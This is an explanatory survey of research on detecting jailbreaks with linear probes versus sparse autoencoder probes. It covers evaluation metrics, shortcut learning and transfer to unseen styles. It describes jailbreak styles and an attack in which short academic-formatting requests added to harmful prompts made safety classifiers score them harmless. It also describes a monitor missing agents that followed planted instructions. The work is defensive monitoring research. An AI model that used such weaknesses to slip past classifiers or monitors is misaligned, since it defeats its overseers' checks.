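# Do linear probes or sparse autoencoder features transfer better to unseen jailbreak styles?

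## Linear probes, sparse autoencoders and jailbreak styles

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to answer a request its developers trained it to refuse. The underlying request stays the same, but its presentation changes. Jailbreak writers attribute the request to a fictional character, translate it into a language that safety training barely covered, split it into innocent-looking parts, or append a string of characters found by an optimisation program. Each of these methods is a jailbreak style. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on twelve styles in *Beyond AUROC*.

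A detector is a separate system that scores each incoming prompt and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The operator decides how to respond to an alarm, for instance by blocking the answer or running a slower and more expensive check. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google's detectors for requests to help with cyberattacks. They want this extra layer because current training does not make refusals robust enough. A second language model could do the checking, but running one of comparable ability on every conversation might double the cost. A cheaper detector reuses the first model's internal activations, which are numbers it computes anyway, and adds only a very small classifier.

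A small classifier can detect jailbreaks from a model's raw activations, as a linear probe does, or from features that a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), extracts from those activations. Since October 2024, researchers have been testing which of the two still works on a jailbreak style absent from the classifier's training data.

Jailbreak styles missing from the training data matter because a detector learns from labelled examples, and people can only label jailbreaks they have already collected. A detector that catches every jailbreak in the styles it trained on may be recognising only features of those styles, such as a persona's name or a template's layout. It would then miss the same request in a new style. To test for this, researchers keep some styles out of training and use them only for testing. These held-out styles are one kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which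 comes from sources or styles that differ from those in training. Kramár and colleagues treat published jailbreaks this way.

Benign prompts need the same care because some of them look harmful. Researchers call these hard negatives. For example, a student who asks how a famous security breach worked uses much of an attacker's vocabulary. A detector that flags anything strange or alarming would do well on held-out jailbreaks but badly on hard negatives.

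### The residual stream and the linear probe

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, it passes a vector, or list of numbers, from layer to layer, and each layer reads the vector and adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the sum of the token's initial embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. It has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The individual entries have no special status, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the layers' matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. If the model represents a concept linearly, the concept is a direction in this space and usually involves many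 entries.

A linear probe looks for one such direction. With h for the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, it computes

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The weights w form a list as long as h, b is a single number, and w·h multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The sigmoid σ maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can serve as an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training adjusts w and b on labelled prompts, using a loss that is largest for confident mistakes. The detector flags a prompt whenever p exceeds a threshold τ. Some papers call this a dense probe because w can put weight on every entry of h.

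With thousands of weights and often only a few thousand training prompts, many choices of w can separate the training set perfectly. Regularisation picks among them by adding a penalty on the weights. An L2 penalty, the sum of the squared weights, favours many small weights spread across all the useful inputs. An L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute weights, drives most weights to exactly zero. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, October 2024), a preliminary note from the AI company Anthropic, and *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) both used L2 for raw activations and L1 for SAE features. This pairing makes sense because rotating the space changes the L1 penalty but not the L2 penalty, so L1 is a sensible choice only where the individual coordinates mean something.

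### Sparse autoencoders and the k-sparse probe

An SAE is an attempt to supply coordinates that do mean something. Researchers train it without labels, on activations the language model produces as it reads large amounts of text. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, set out a standard version. The first half, the encoder, computes one number for each entry i in a large dictionary:

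fᵢ(h) = ReLU(eᵢ·h + cᵢ).

ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each dictionary entry is an SAE feature (some papers say "latent"), and fᵢ(h) is its activation strength on that token. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the original vector as a weighted sum:

ĥ = a + Σᵢ fᵢ(h) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the direction in the residual stream that belongs to feature i and a is a constant vector. The result ĥ is the SAE reconstruction. Training minimises the average, over many tokens, of

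‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(h) ‖dᵢ‖.

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on feature activations, which pushes most features to zero on any given token, and λ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. The penalty multiplies each activation by ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the feature's direction. Otherwise, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. Some later designs control the number of active features instead of their total strength.

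Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. Many features had a meaning a person could name, and many responded to the same concept in several languages, which would be useful in a detector that may be given translated jailbreaks. But a classifier built on the features alone misses up to 35 percent of the variance. The amount of variance lost is a poor guide to whether the loss matters for detecting harm. Comparing a linear probe trained on the reconstruction ĥ with one trained on the original activations h would test this more directly.

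The usual classifier on top of an SAE is the k-sparse SAE probe, a linear classifier limited to k features. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) introduced k-sparse probing and applied it to individual neurons. The first step in building such a probe is choosing the k features, and there are two common ways to do this.

The mean-difference method averages each feature's activation over the harmful training prompts, subtracts its average over the benign ones, and keeps the k features with the largest absolute difference. Kantamneni and colleagues do this with k at 16 or 128, then fit a logistic regression (the same sigmoid classifier as above) to the chosen features. The alternative is to fit an L1-penalised regression to all the features together, tune the penalty until about k weights are nonzero, and refit those features without a penalty. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google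 DeepMind tried both. Mean difference scores each feature separately, so it can select near-duplicates. The joint regression is less likely to do so because a second copy of the same information adds little to the fit.

Before the ReLU, each SAE feature is a linear function of h, so a probe on a single feature is a linear probe whose direction the SAE fixed in advance. The only difference is that the ReLU sets negative feature values to zero. The two methods differ in how freely they can choose directions. On a residual stream with 4,000 entries, a dense probe has 4,001 parameters to fit and a 16-sparse SAE probe has 17, although someone also has to choose the 16 features from a dictionary that may hold a million.

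### From many tokens to one score

Everything so far concerns a single token, but the detector has to classify a whole prompt. One option is to read only the last token, on the assumption that the model has processed the whole prompt by then and carried the relevant information forward. Kantamneni and colleagues do this in most of their tests.

Another option is max pooling. An SAE probe records each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt and gives those maxima to the classifier. A linear probe scores every token and keeps the highest score. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that taking the maximum of each raw entry of the residual stream works badly, as expected, since the entries have no meaning of their own. Mean pooling averages the token scores and is the standard linear probe in Kramár and colleagues' comparison. In attention pooling, training also fits how much each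 token counts.

The way a probe pools across tokens can change the result of a comparison. Averaging can hide one harmful sentence in a long document. Taking the maximum will detect it, but every additional token is another chance for a false alarm. Bricken and colleagues estimate that max pooling gives the classifier about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using only the last token, and they suspect that this helps it overfit to synthetic training data. If an SAE probe with max pooling beats a linear probe on the last token, the difference may be due to the pooling.

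### AUROC and what it leaves out

Most of the comparisons report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful prompts caught against the share of benign prompts flagged as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area under it equals the probability that a random harmful prompt scores above a random benign one, with ties counting half. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

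AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the score of a harmful example and S⁻ that of a benign one. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. No threshold appears in the formula, which is convenient for comparing methods and a problem for anyone who has to run one.

Suppose that out of every 100 benign prompts, 6 hard negatives score above every harmful prompt and the other 94 score below every harmful prompt. The AUROC is 0.94, but if we allow at most 5 false alarms per 100 benign prompts, the threshold has to be above all the harmful prompts, so the detector catches none of them. In general, at a false-alarm rate α, the share of harmful prompts missed can be as high as (1 − AUROC) / α. At a 1 percent false-alarm rate, an AUROC of 0.999 limits the misses to a tenth of the harmful prompts, and an AUROC of 0.99 sets no useful limit.

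Gao reports a case close to this extreme. A monitor watched an AI agent that had just read a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would follow it. The monitor's AUROC was 0.922, but at a threshold set for 5 percent false alarms it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the instruction at least once, a failure that the AUROC alone could not have revealed. However, the false-alarm budget was a harder standard than the AUROC, because Gao set it over cases of ten attempts each but computed the AUROC over single attempts. The 38 cases also fell short of the minimum of 40 that Gao had fixed beforehand.

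The threshold may not transfer either. Tehabsim and colleagues set theirs the usual way, at the score that only 5 percent of a set of benign prompts exceed. With a threshold set on curated instructions, a linear probe on Llama-2 flagged 19.8 percent of prompts from real users, nearly four times the intended false alarm rate. Operators care a great deal about this rate. When Kramár and colleagues choose a threshold, they weight the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the rate of missed attacks. Some tests cannot use AUROC, which needs both malicious and benign examples. In the leave-one-dataset-out test of *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), eleven of the seventeen datasets contain only one kind.

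### What a probe can learn from its training data

Smith and colleagues divide the patterns that a probe can learn into noise, spurious correlations and true signal. Noise fits the particular training examples by chance. It fails on new prompts from the same sources, and more training data removes it. A spurious correlation, or shortcut, predicts the label throughout the training sources but not in other sources. True signal predicts the label in both the training sources and others.

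A test set drawn from the same sources as the training set will reveal noise but not shortcuts, because the shortcuts still work on it. Bricken and colleagues found a shortcut in their synthetic prompts about bioweapons. Requests for academic formatting appeared mostly in the harmless examples, so the classifier learned to associate such formatting with harmlessness. Kantamneni and colleagues found another in a dataset of human and machine-written texts. The machine-written texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space, and a single SAE feature that fires mainly on punctuation reached an AUROC of 0.82. The remedy for shortcuts is data curation, which means choosing, balancing, rewriting and cleaning the training examples until the label depends on the intended concept.

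With enough data to average out the noise, a probe's performance on a held-out jailbreak style depends on how much it relies on shortcuts and how much on signal. SAEs seemed to have an advantage here. Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to be a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, such as danger and violence, each with its own SAE feature or small cluster of features. If so, a probe restricted to a few features would find those concepts and use little else, while a dense probe could combine many weak patterns in the training data. Kantamneni and colleagues also hoped that SAE features would provide a useful inductive bias, a built-in preference for some solutions over others.

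The argument is reasonable but assumes a lot. After linear probes did better on held-out jailbreaks in their March 2025 experiment, Smith and colleagues listed ways the argument could fail. Even in a perfect dictionary, harmful intent may not reduce to a few concepts, partly because labels reflect the values of the people who write them. A real dictionary may lack some of the relevant directions or represent them imprecisely. It may also represent shortcuts as cleanly as the signal, in which case sparsity would not favor the signal.

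### An invented example

An example with two made-up numbers per prompt shows how a classifier can fail when it relies on a shortcut that cleanly separates its training data. Smith and colleagues found the same shortcut in an early version of their data, where every harmful prompt was an instruction and only the harmless set contained questions.

Let s be how strongly the activations express harmful intent, and let q be 1 if the prompt is a question and 0 otherwise. In training, every benign prompt has s = 0 and q = 1, and every harmful prompt has s = 1 and q = 0. The maximum-margin probe, whose boundary lies as far as possible from both groups, scores a prompt as s − q and flags it if the score is above zero. It classifies every training prompt correctly. Suppose it then scores two new prompts, a harmless instruction and a jailbreak in a held-out style that disguises its intent and is phrased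 as a question.

| Prompt | s | q | Probe on both, s − q | Probe on intent, 2s − 1 | Probe on question marks, 1 − 2q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign question (training) | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Harmful instruction (training) | 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Held-out jailbreak | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | −1 |
| Benign instruction | 0.1 | 0 | +0.1 | −0.8 | +1 |

The probe that scores s − q gets both new prompts wrong. It lets the jailbreak through at −0.4 and flags the harmless instruction at +0.1. The probe has the information to tell them apart, since s is 0.6 for the jailbreak and 0.1 for the harmless instruction, but its weight on q outweighs that difference.

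If the benign and harmful training prompts each include equal numbers of questions and instructions, question marks no longer predict whether a prompt is harmful. The maximum-margin probe then becomes 2s − 1 and classifies both new prompts correctly. This is the same kind of dense probe as before, trained on different data.

Sparsity does not reliably achieve this without the curation. A probe limited to one feature cannot use both s and q. If it uses s, it scores 2s − 1 and gets everything right, even though it trained on the unbalanced data. But it could just as easily use q, because the mean difference between the classes is exactly 1 for both features, so ranking them by that difference produces a tie. L1 regression also produces a tie, because moving weight from s to q and adjusting b to match changes neither the training scores nor the penalty. An L2 penalty breaks the tie by splitting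 the weight evenly, which gives the dense probe s − q. The dense probe therefore always puts half its weight on the shortcut, while the one-feature probe puts all or none of its weight there. If the one-feature probe uses q, its errors on the new prompts, at −1 and +1, are larger than the dense probe's.

In real data, the intent and question-mark features would rarely tie exactly, and the shortcut, question marks, could well have the larger mean difference. A question mark is either present or absent, while intent comes in degrees and an SAE may capture it poorly. If the intent feature averaged 0.8 on harmful training prompts and 0.1 on benign ones, its mean difference would be 0.7, compared with 1 for question marks, and the one-feature probe would always use question marks.

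## First comparisons, October 2024 to April 2025

In October 2024, Bricken and colleagues published a note that they asked readers to treat like early results shared at a lab meeting. They studied only prompts about biological weapons, training classifiers to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, once on a language model's raw activations and once on SAE features. Fine-tuning and system prompts already reduce harmful answers, but a classifier might fail on different prompts than those methods do, in which case a developer could add it on top of them.

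### Synthetic and human-written prompts

Bricken and colleagues trained the classifiers on synthetic prompts and tested them on several other synthetic sets and one set of human-written prompts. They ran the comparison on two models, a research model with 18 layers and the much larger Claude 3 Sonnet, using an SAE with a million features for Sonnet. The classifiers took their inputs from the residual stream at the middle layer.

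On the small model, max-pooled features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets. On Sonnet, max-pooled features did best on the synthetic sets, but raw activations did slightly better on the human-written prompts. The human-written result deserves some weight because the synthetic test prompts probably share shortcuts with the synthetic training prompts.

The result most favourable to SAEs came from one of Bricken and colleagues' synthetic sets, after they translated it into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded it in base64, which turns any data into a string of letters and digits. The feature classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96 on this set and the raw-activation classifier 0.90, a wider gap than on the untranslated prompts. They also give an example in which text-message shorthand changed the raw-activation classifier's classification of a harmless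 question about recovering from pneumonia, but not the feature classifier's.

Jailbreak writers use translation and encoding to get past safety training, so this is the part of the note closest to a test on a held-out style. But it covers only one set of prompts on one topic, and extra biology text gave the SAE an advantage over the raw classifier.

Bricken and colleagues found that the features' results depended on three set-up choices, one of which was the share of synthetic data about biology in the SAE's training mix. They raised this share to make the SAE's biology features more accurate, going up to 90 percent for the SAE behind the 0.96 result. Scores rose on every test set except the human-written one. The extra text had no labels, so it gave the classifier no additional training examples, but the SAE had been trained on material much like the synthetic test sets. A linear probe on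 raw activations has no comparable training stage. A developer who doesn't know the topic of the next jailbreak could not tune the SAE in this way.

Chat tags, which mark where the human's and the assistant's turns begin in a chat model's training conversations, also affected the results. The data used to train the SAE and the classifier should include these tags if the language model was trained on them, and omit them otherwise. Adding the tags to the classifier's data improved the feature classifier. Consistent tags also helped the raw classifier, so inconsistent tags can put either classifier at a disadvantage in a comparison.

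The last choice was how to pool across tokens. With max pooling, classifiers trained on features beat those trained on raw activations on every synthetic set. On the human-written prompts, max pooling did worse than using the last token alone, perhaps because it overfits to the synthetic data.

The researchers also trained a separate classifier on the SAE's residual, which is the original activation minus the SAE reconstruction (h − ĥ), and gave its predicted probability to the feature classifier as an extra input. In a Sonnet run that used only the last token, features had done worse than raw activations, and this addition closed the gap. But the residual seems to hold more than what the dictionary missed, because a classifier on the residual alone did about as well as one on the features or the raw activations. The improvement is therefore weaker evidence that the SAE had discarded useful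 information. The researchers guess that the L1 penalty makes feature activations too small, which leaves a remnant of every feature in the residual, but they did not test this.

### The academic-formatting feature

A person can interpret each weight in a feature classifier by looking up the texts on which the corresponding feature is active. Bricken and colleagues found the academic-formatting shortcut this way. A feature that responded to instructions about things like word counts and italics often had a large negative weight, which pushed the prediction towards "harmless".

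In the first three synthetic sets, the feature was active on 10 to 15 percent of prompts, most of them harmless. Setting the feature to zero and retraining the classifier lowered scores on the synthetic sets, except the fourth and fifth, and left scores on the human-written set about the same. So part of the classifier's apparent skill on some synthetic sets came from a pattern that didn't help with human-written prompts. On those synthetic sets alone, removing the feature would have looked like a mistake.

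Bricken and colleagues then used this shortcut to attack the classifiers. They randomly picked 300 harmful prompts that were correctly labeled in the training data, all of which the classifiers scored as very likely harmful. They made three versions of each prompt by adding a different request for academic formatting to the end. The requests were only a sentence or two long and irrelevant to whether the prompt was harmful, but both classifiers scored almost all of the 900 resulting prompts as harmless.

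The raw classifier failed along with the feature classifier. It had learned the same shortcut from the same data, but nobody could have seen this from its weights. Bricken and colleagues tried to build an attack from the raw classifier alone. They took the entries of the residual stream with the largest weights, looked at the texts that activated those entries most, and found that many ended in a polite thank-you. When they added such thanks to harmful prompts, both classifiers still flagged the vast majority.

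In this experiment, the SAE helped find the flaw but did not protect the classifier from it. Although the L1 penalty limited how many features the classifier could use, the formatting feature was predictive enough to remain. The formatting feature plays the same role as q in the invented question mark example.

A more readable classifier can also perform worse. Bricken and colleagues trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether a feature for dangerous pathogens is active. Trees trained on features did better than trees trained on raw activations, but both did worse than logistic regression. They concluded that raw activations are a strong baseline, that features add a good deal of complexity, and that a developer who cares mainly about performance may prefer raw activations.

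### Adding SAE probes to a set of baselines

Testing whether SAE probes are better in general requires more than one topic and a handful of test sets. In February 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 datasets, each a yes-or-no classification task. The tasks range from identifying whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page to judging whether one sentence logically follows from another. They mostly used Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs trained on the Gemma 2 models.

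They expected SAE probes to lose under ordinary conditions. With 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, a dense probe has enough data to find a good direction, while the SAE has already lost some information. The hope was that SAEs would win where a good direction is hard to learn. Kantamneni and colleagues tested four such conditions:

- scarce data, with as few as 2 training examples and at most 1,024
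- class imbalance, with positive examples making up anywhere from 5 to 95 percent of the data
- label noise, with up to half of the training labels flipped at random
- distribution shift, with test prompts that differ from the training prompts in language, names or difficulty

Their way of keeping score, which they call the quiver of arrows, imitates a practitioner who can choose among several methods. The baselines on raw activations are logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. The practitioner trains all five, keeps the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and calls it m. Then the practitioner adds the SAE probes to the set and chooses again by the same rule, which gives m′. The value of the SAE probes on that dataset is

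gain = AUROC(m′) − AUROC(m),

with both AUROCs measured on test data that played no part in the choice. If the practitioner still picks a baseline the second time, the gain is zero. If an SAE probe looks better on the validation data and turns out worse on the test data, the gain is negative.

This guards against counting lucky wins. With several SAE probes and 113 datasets, some SAE probe will score best on some test sets by chance. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Subhash and Josh, the paper's first authors, say they were nearly misled by early SAE wins on very noisy datasets. When they chose the method by validation score instead of taking the best test score, they could no longer tell in advance which method would win, so the earlier wins were probably due to chance.

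Under ordinary conditions, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. With scarce data or imbalanced classes, the practitioner picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, with no meaningful gain at any level of scarcity or imbalance. These choices mean little for very small training sets, because most methods scored perfectly on the validation data and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of the SAE.

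The quiver method needs validation data that resembles the test data, so it could not be used for label noise or distribution shift. In those two settings, the researchers compared logistic regression directly with one SAE probe, and logistic regression did better on average in both. They repeated all the experiments except distribution shift on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and again found no advantage for SAEs. Across eight SAE designs, the average score rose slightly with publication date, but the trend was not statistically significant.

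The quiver may be unfair to SAEs, because adding several SAE probes at once gives the practitioner more chances to pick one that happens to suit the validation data. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that the best SAE probe also loses to the best baseline on the test data.

A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh questioned the choice of layer. Every Gemma 2 9B probe read layer 20, which Kantamneni and colleagues chose because the baselines did best there on average. Some concepts may have a clean direction at another layer. A dense probe can partly make up for a poorly chosen layer by combining many weak clues, but a probe limited to 16 or 128 features is less able to do this. Someone in the thread agreed that the choice favours the baselines somewhat, but said they would be surprised if it made a big difference. The first commenter also suggested, as Smith and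 colleagues do, that some concepts may not reduce to a few features even in a perfect dictionary.

### Finding bad data without an SAE

After these results, the best remaining argument for SAE probes was that their weights reveal flaws in the training data, as with the academic-formatting feature. Kantamneni and colleagues used SAE features to find two such flaws, then checked whether they could have found them without SAE features.

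CoLA is a widely used dataset of sentences labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE feature seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences and reached an AUROC of 0.76 on its own. Many of the sentences on which the feature and the label disagreed were plainly ungrammatical but labeled grammatical. Three language models judged 1,000 of the dataset's sentences, and their majority vote contradicted the label in 25 percent of cases. But an ordinary logistic regression on raw activations also revealed these labeling errors. Most of the sentences that it confidently classified as ungrammatical, against the label, were ungrammatical.

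On the mislabelled sentences, the single SAE feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than a 128-feature SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression. A classifier with very few weights has little capacity to fit wrong labels. Over all the sentences, though, the three had about the same accuracy on the corrected labels, so the single feature must have done worse than the others where the original labels were right.

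The second flaw was the punctuation shortcut in the dataset of human- and machine-written texts. To find it without an SAE, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the linear probe trained on that dataset over 2.8 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. The highest-scoring tokens were mostly punctuation marks.

This simple check casts some doubt on how Bricken and colleagues judged raw activations as a tool for finding shortcuts. They looked at single entries of the residual stream, but the classifier uses the probe's full direction. Scoring ordinary text with that direction might have turned up academic formatting too. Nobody reported trying this on the bioweapons data.

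The method reveals only what the probe responds to most strongly, so Subhash and Josh think it would miss a shortcut that was the second or third most important pattern. An SAE probe avoids this limit because it lists its features separately. They also found using SAE features considerably easier because Neuronpedia, a public website, already has descriptions and example texts for them. That spring, researchers disputed whether SAEs were responsible for the improvement when a probe did better on cleaned data.

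### More favourable results and their baselines

Kantamneni and colleagues gave two possible explanations for why SAEs did worse in their results than in those of Bricken and colleagues. One was pooling, and the other was that bioweapons prompts may be one of the few tasks where SAE probes do better. They could not check the second explanation without the data.

Their main experiments gave every method only the last token, and there SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 percent of datasets. They then took 60 datasets at random and let the SAE probes use each feature's maximum over the whole prompt, while the baselines still read the last token. The SAE probes now won 19.6 percent of the time. That looks like a large improvement, but one side had gained access to the whole prompt and the other had not. So they gave the linear probe attention pooling. For a prompt with residual-stream vectors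 h₁ to hₙ, the score is

Σₜ aₜ (v·hₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ).

The direction v scores each token as an ordinary probe would, and a second direction, q, sets the weights aₜ, which add up to 1. When the baselines included this attention probe, and both the SAE probes and the baselines could use either pooled or last-token versions, the SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7 percent. More than half of their apparent gain from pooling had come from comparison with a weak baseline.

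Kantamneni and colleagues believe the same thing happened in the bioweapons experiments, where the pooled baseline took the maximum of each raw entry. The explanation is plausible, but nobody has run an attention probe on those prompts.

Two other studies from early 2025 had better results for SAEs. In one of them, *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) of OpenAI used activations from GPT-4o, a far larger model than the ones Kantamneni and colleagues could use. Their SAE had 512,000 features. They trained it on 136 billion tokens of general text and then on 7.7 billion tokens of chat conversations. None of this data was chosen for the classification tasks, so one of the doubts about the bioweapons result doesn't apply here.

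Tillman and Mossing compared SAE probes with raw probes on four tasks. Two were detecting harassment and detecting violence in 2,610 expert-labelled passages, with 522 held back for testing. The third was judging whether GPT-4o had answered a factual question correctly, and the fourth was telling positive film reviews from negative ones. The SAE probe used max pooling and the 1,000 features with the largest mean difference, while the basic raw probe read the last token. SAE probes beat the basic raw probe overall, and Tillman and Mossing recommend them when a developer has the resources to train an SAE but not to run extra computation on every prompt.

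The exception was film reviews, where the max-pooled SAE probe did worse than last-token probes when training examples were few. An SAE probe on the last token alone also did better than the pooled one. Tillman and Mossing suspect that the last token of a review already captures the sentiment, so the other tokens add mostly noise. If so, pooling helps either kind of probe when the evidence is scattered through the text, but hurts when the last token already contains it. They also found that max pooling made the probe on raw activations worse. But they did not test a trained attention probe on raw activations, the baseline that had reduced the SAE's share of wins in the other study.

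The comparison did include a different strong competitor, called prompted probing. The monitor adds a question at the end of the passage, such as whether it contains violence, and the linear probe reads the last token after the question. The model needs the relevant information at that token to answer the question. Prompted probing performed best with few training examples and matched SAE probes with many. However, it requires the model to process the passage again with the question attached, while an ordinary probe reuses activations the model has already computed.

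Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached the most favourable conclusion about SAEs, using a different kind of probe. They applied the Gemma Scope SAEs to three Gemma 2 models and kept all the features instead of selecting a few. They summed each feature's activations over all tokens in the text, converted sums greater than 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and used logistic regression on these values to make the prediction. The baselines were a linear probe on the last token and a classifier based on word frequencies.

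The SAE classifiers had macro F1 scores above 0.8, and above 0.85 on average for the larger models, and they beat both baselines on most tasks. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each class. A class's F1 score combines the share of its members that the classifier finds with the share of the classifier's assignments to that class that are correct.

As in Tillman and Mossing's study, the SAE features come from the whole text, while the raw activations come from one token. Summing over tokens may also let the classifier use length as a shortcut where length happens to predict the label, because longer prompts have larger sums and so push more features past the threshold. On three news datasets, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single feature that seemed to track text length reached an AUROC of about 0.99.

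Kantamneni and colleagues also converted features to ones and zeros, with the same threshold of 1, and found that this made SAE probes worse. They took each feature's maximum instead of its sum and kept only 128 features, so their test was not an exact repeat. Still, their result suggests that the conversion did not cause the SAE's lead.

The size of the lead is also uncertain. In an experiment on toxic comments in several languages, Gallifant and colleagues report scores of 0.85 to 0.90 for the SAE classifiers and 0.80 to 0.85 for the raw probe. But their detailed table for the same task shows much smaller differences, at most 0.014 in either direction. The table covers two models, at three layers each, with the comments in the original language and in English translation. SAE features score higher in seven of the twelve comparisons, the raw probe scores higher in four, and one is a tie.

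The table below sets out which tokens each side could use.

| Study | SAE probe uses | Raw-activation baseline uses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum over the prompt, or last token | Maximum of each entry, or last token | SAE level or slightly ahead on synthetic prompts; raw slightly ahead on human ones (Sonnet) |
| Kantamneni and colleagues, main test | Last token | Last token | SAE wins 2.2% |
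| Same, SAE pooled | Maximum over the prompt | Last token | SAE wins 19.6% |
| Same, both pooled | Maximum over the prompt, or last token | Attention pooling, or last token | SAE wins 8.7% |
| Tillman and Mossing | Maximum over the prompt | Last token | SAE ahead, except on film reviews with little data |
| Gallifant and colleagues | Sum over the text, as 1 or 0 | Last token | SAE ahead on most tasks |

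SAE probes do best when they can use every token in the prompt and the baseline can use only the last, and most of the comparisons that favour them are of this kind. This difference doesn't explain all their wins, since they still won 8.7 percent of the time against baselines that also pooled across tokens, compared with 2.2 percent when both sides had only the last token. SAE features are also easy to pool, because taking a maximum across tokens needs no further training.

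### Other languages and formats

All four studies tested probes on a language missing from the training data, which is the closest they came to testing an unseen jailbreak style. The results conflict with the 0.96 versus 0.90 reported in the bioweapons note.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight datasets in which the test data differed from the training data. Three had test prompts in another language, three altered the names of historical figures or replaced the figures with cartoon characters, and two were harder versions of the grammar and entailment tasks. On average, SAE probes did worse than logistic regression.

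They traced one failure to a single feature, described as "mentions of living rooms". It detected whether an English sentence contains the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99, but its AUROC on French test sentences was only 0.64. They then had the phrase translated into 15 languages. The feature was more active on the English phrase than on any translation, and it was inactive on the French one.

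The living-room feature looked right for the task and had a fitting description, but it covered only the English form of the concept. This differs from a shortcut like the academic-formatting feature, which anyone could see from its description had nothing to do with harm. The living-room problem may be more worrying for jailbreak detection, because someone checking features by their descriptions would have kept that feature.

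Kantamneni and colleagues tried such a check. For three tasks on which SAE probes had transferred badly, they took the eight features with the largest mean difference, had one language model describe them, and had another rank them by relevance. Keeping only the top-ranked feature raised the AUROC on the shifted data by 0.024 in one task and 0.052 in another, and did not help in the third. These gains were small compared with the drop caused by the shift. In the living-room task, the lowest-ranked feature, which the first model had described as being about laboratory equipment, scored 0.65 on the French sentences, slightly better than the living-room feature.

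Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English passages about harassment and violence and tested them on passages in other languages. They also trained probes on single prompts and tested them on multi-turn conversations, making four cases in all. In two of the four, both with English training data, SAE probes did worse on the new data than raw probes that had scored the same on the familiar data. Prompted probing matched or beat the ordinary raw probe in all four cases.

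This measure slightly disadvantages SAEs. Because it holds the score on familiar data fixed, a probe on SAE features can do better on both familiar and new data and still rank lower if its lead is smaller on the new data. An operator would be happy with such a probe. The test sets were also small. Only 149 of the 522 test passages contained harassment, and splitting them by language leaves even fewer in each group. Tillman and Mossing call their finding consistent with earlier work, including that of Bricken and colleagues. It is consistent with the results on human-written bioweapons prompts, but not with those on the translated and encoded prompts.

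Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers trained on English comments scored 15 to 20 percent lower in other languages than classifiers trained in those languages. Classifiers using the full set of features reached the highest scores, but their scores varied more from case to case than the raw probe's and were especially low for transfer from German to Chinese.

Several differences might explain why the bioweapons result doesn't match the others. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on data heavy in biology, while the other studies used general-purpose SAEs. The concepts also differed. A feature for dangerous pathogens may work across many languages, as many of the features Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet do, while detecting the words "living room" may depend on features tied to English spelling. The weaker raw baseline could also explain part of the gap. Nobody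 varied these factors one at a time, so the 0.96 remains a promising result under favourable conditions.

Translation also disguises a request less than role play or an optimised suffix does, since it leaves the request itself intact. Of these studies, only the one by Gallifant and colleagues included a jailbreak dataset. They tested on it by five-fold cross-validation, which splits one dataset into fifths and tests on each in turn, so the test jailbreaks came from the same collection as the training jailbreaks. They call training on one domain and testing on another a crucial next step. Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind had already held out jailbreaks in a March 2025 experiment.

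## The DeepMind test on held-out jailbreaks, March 2025

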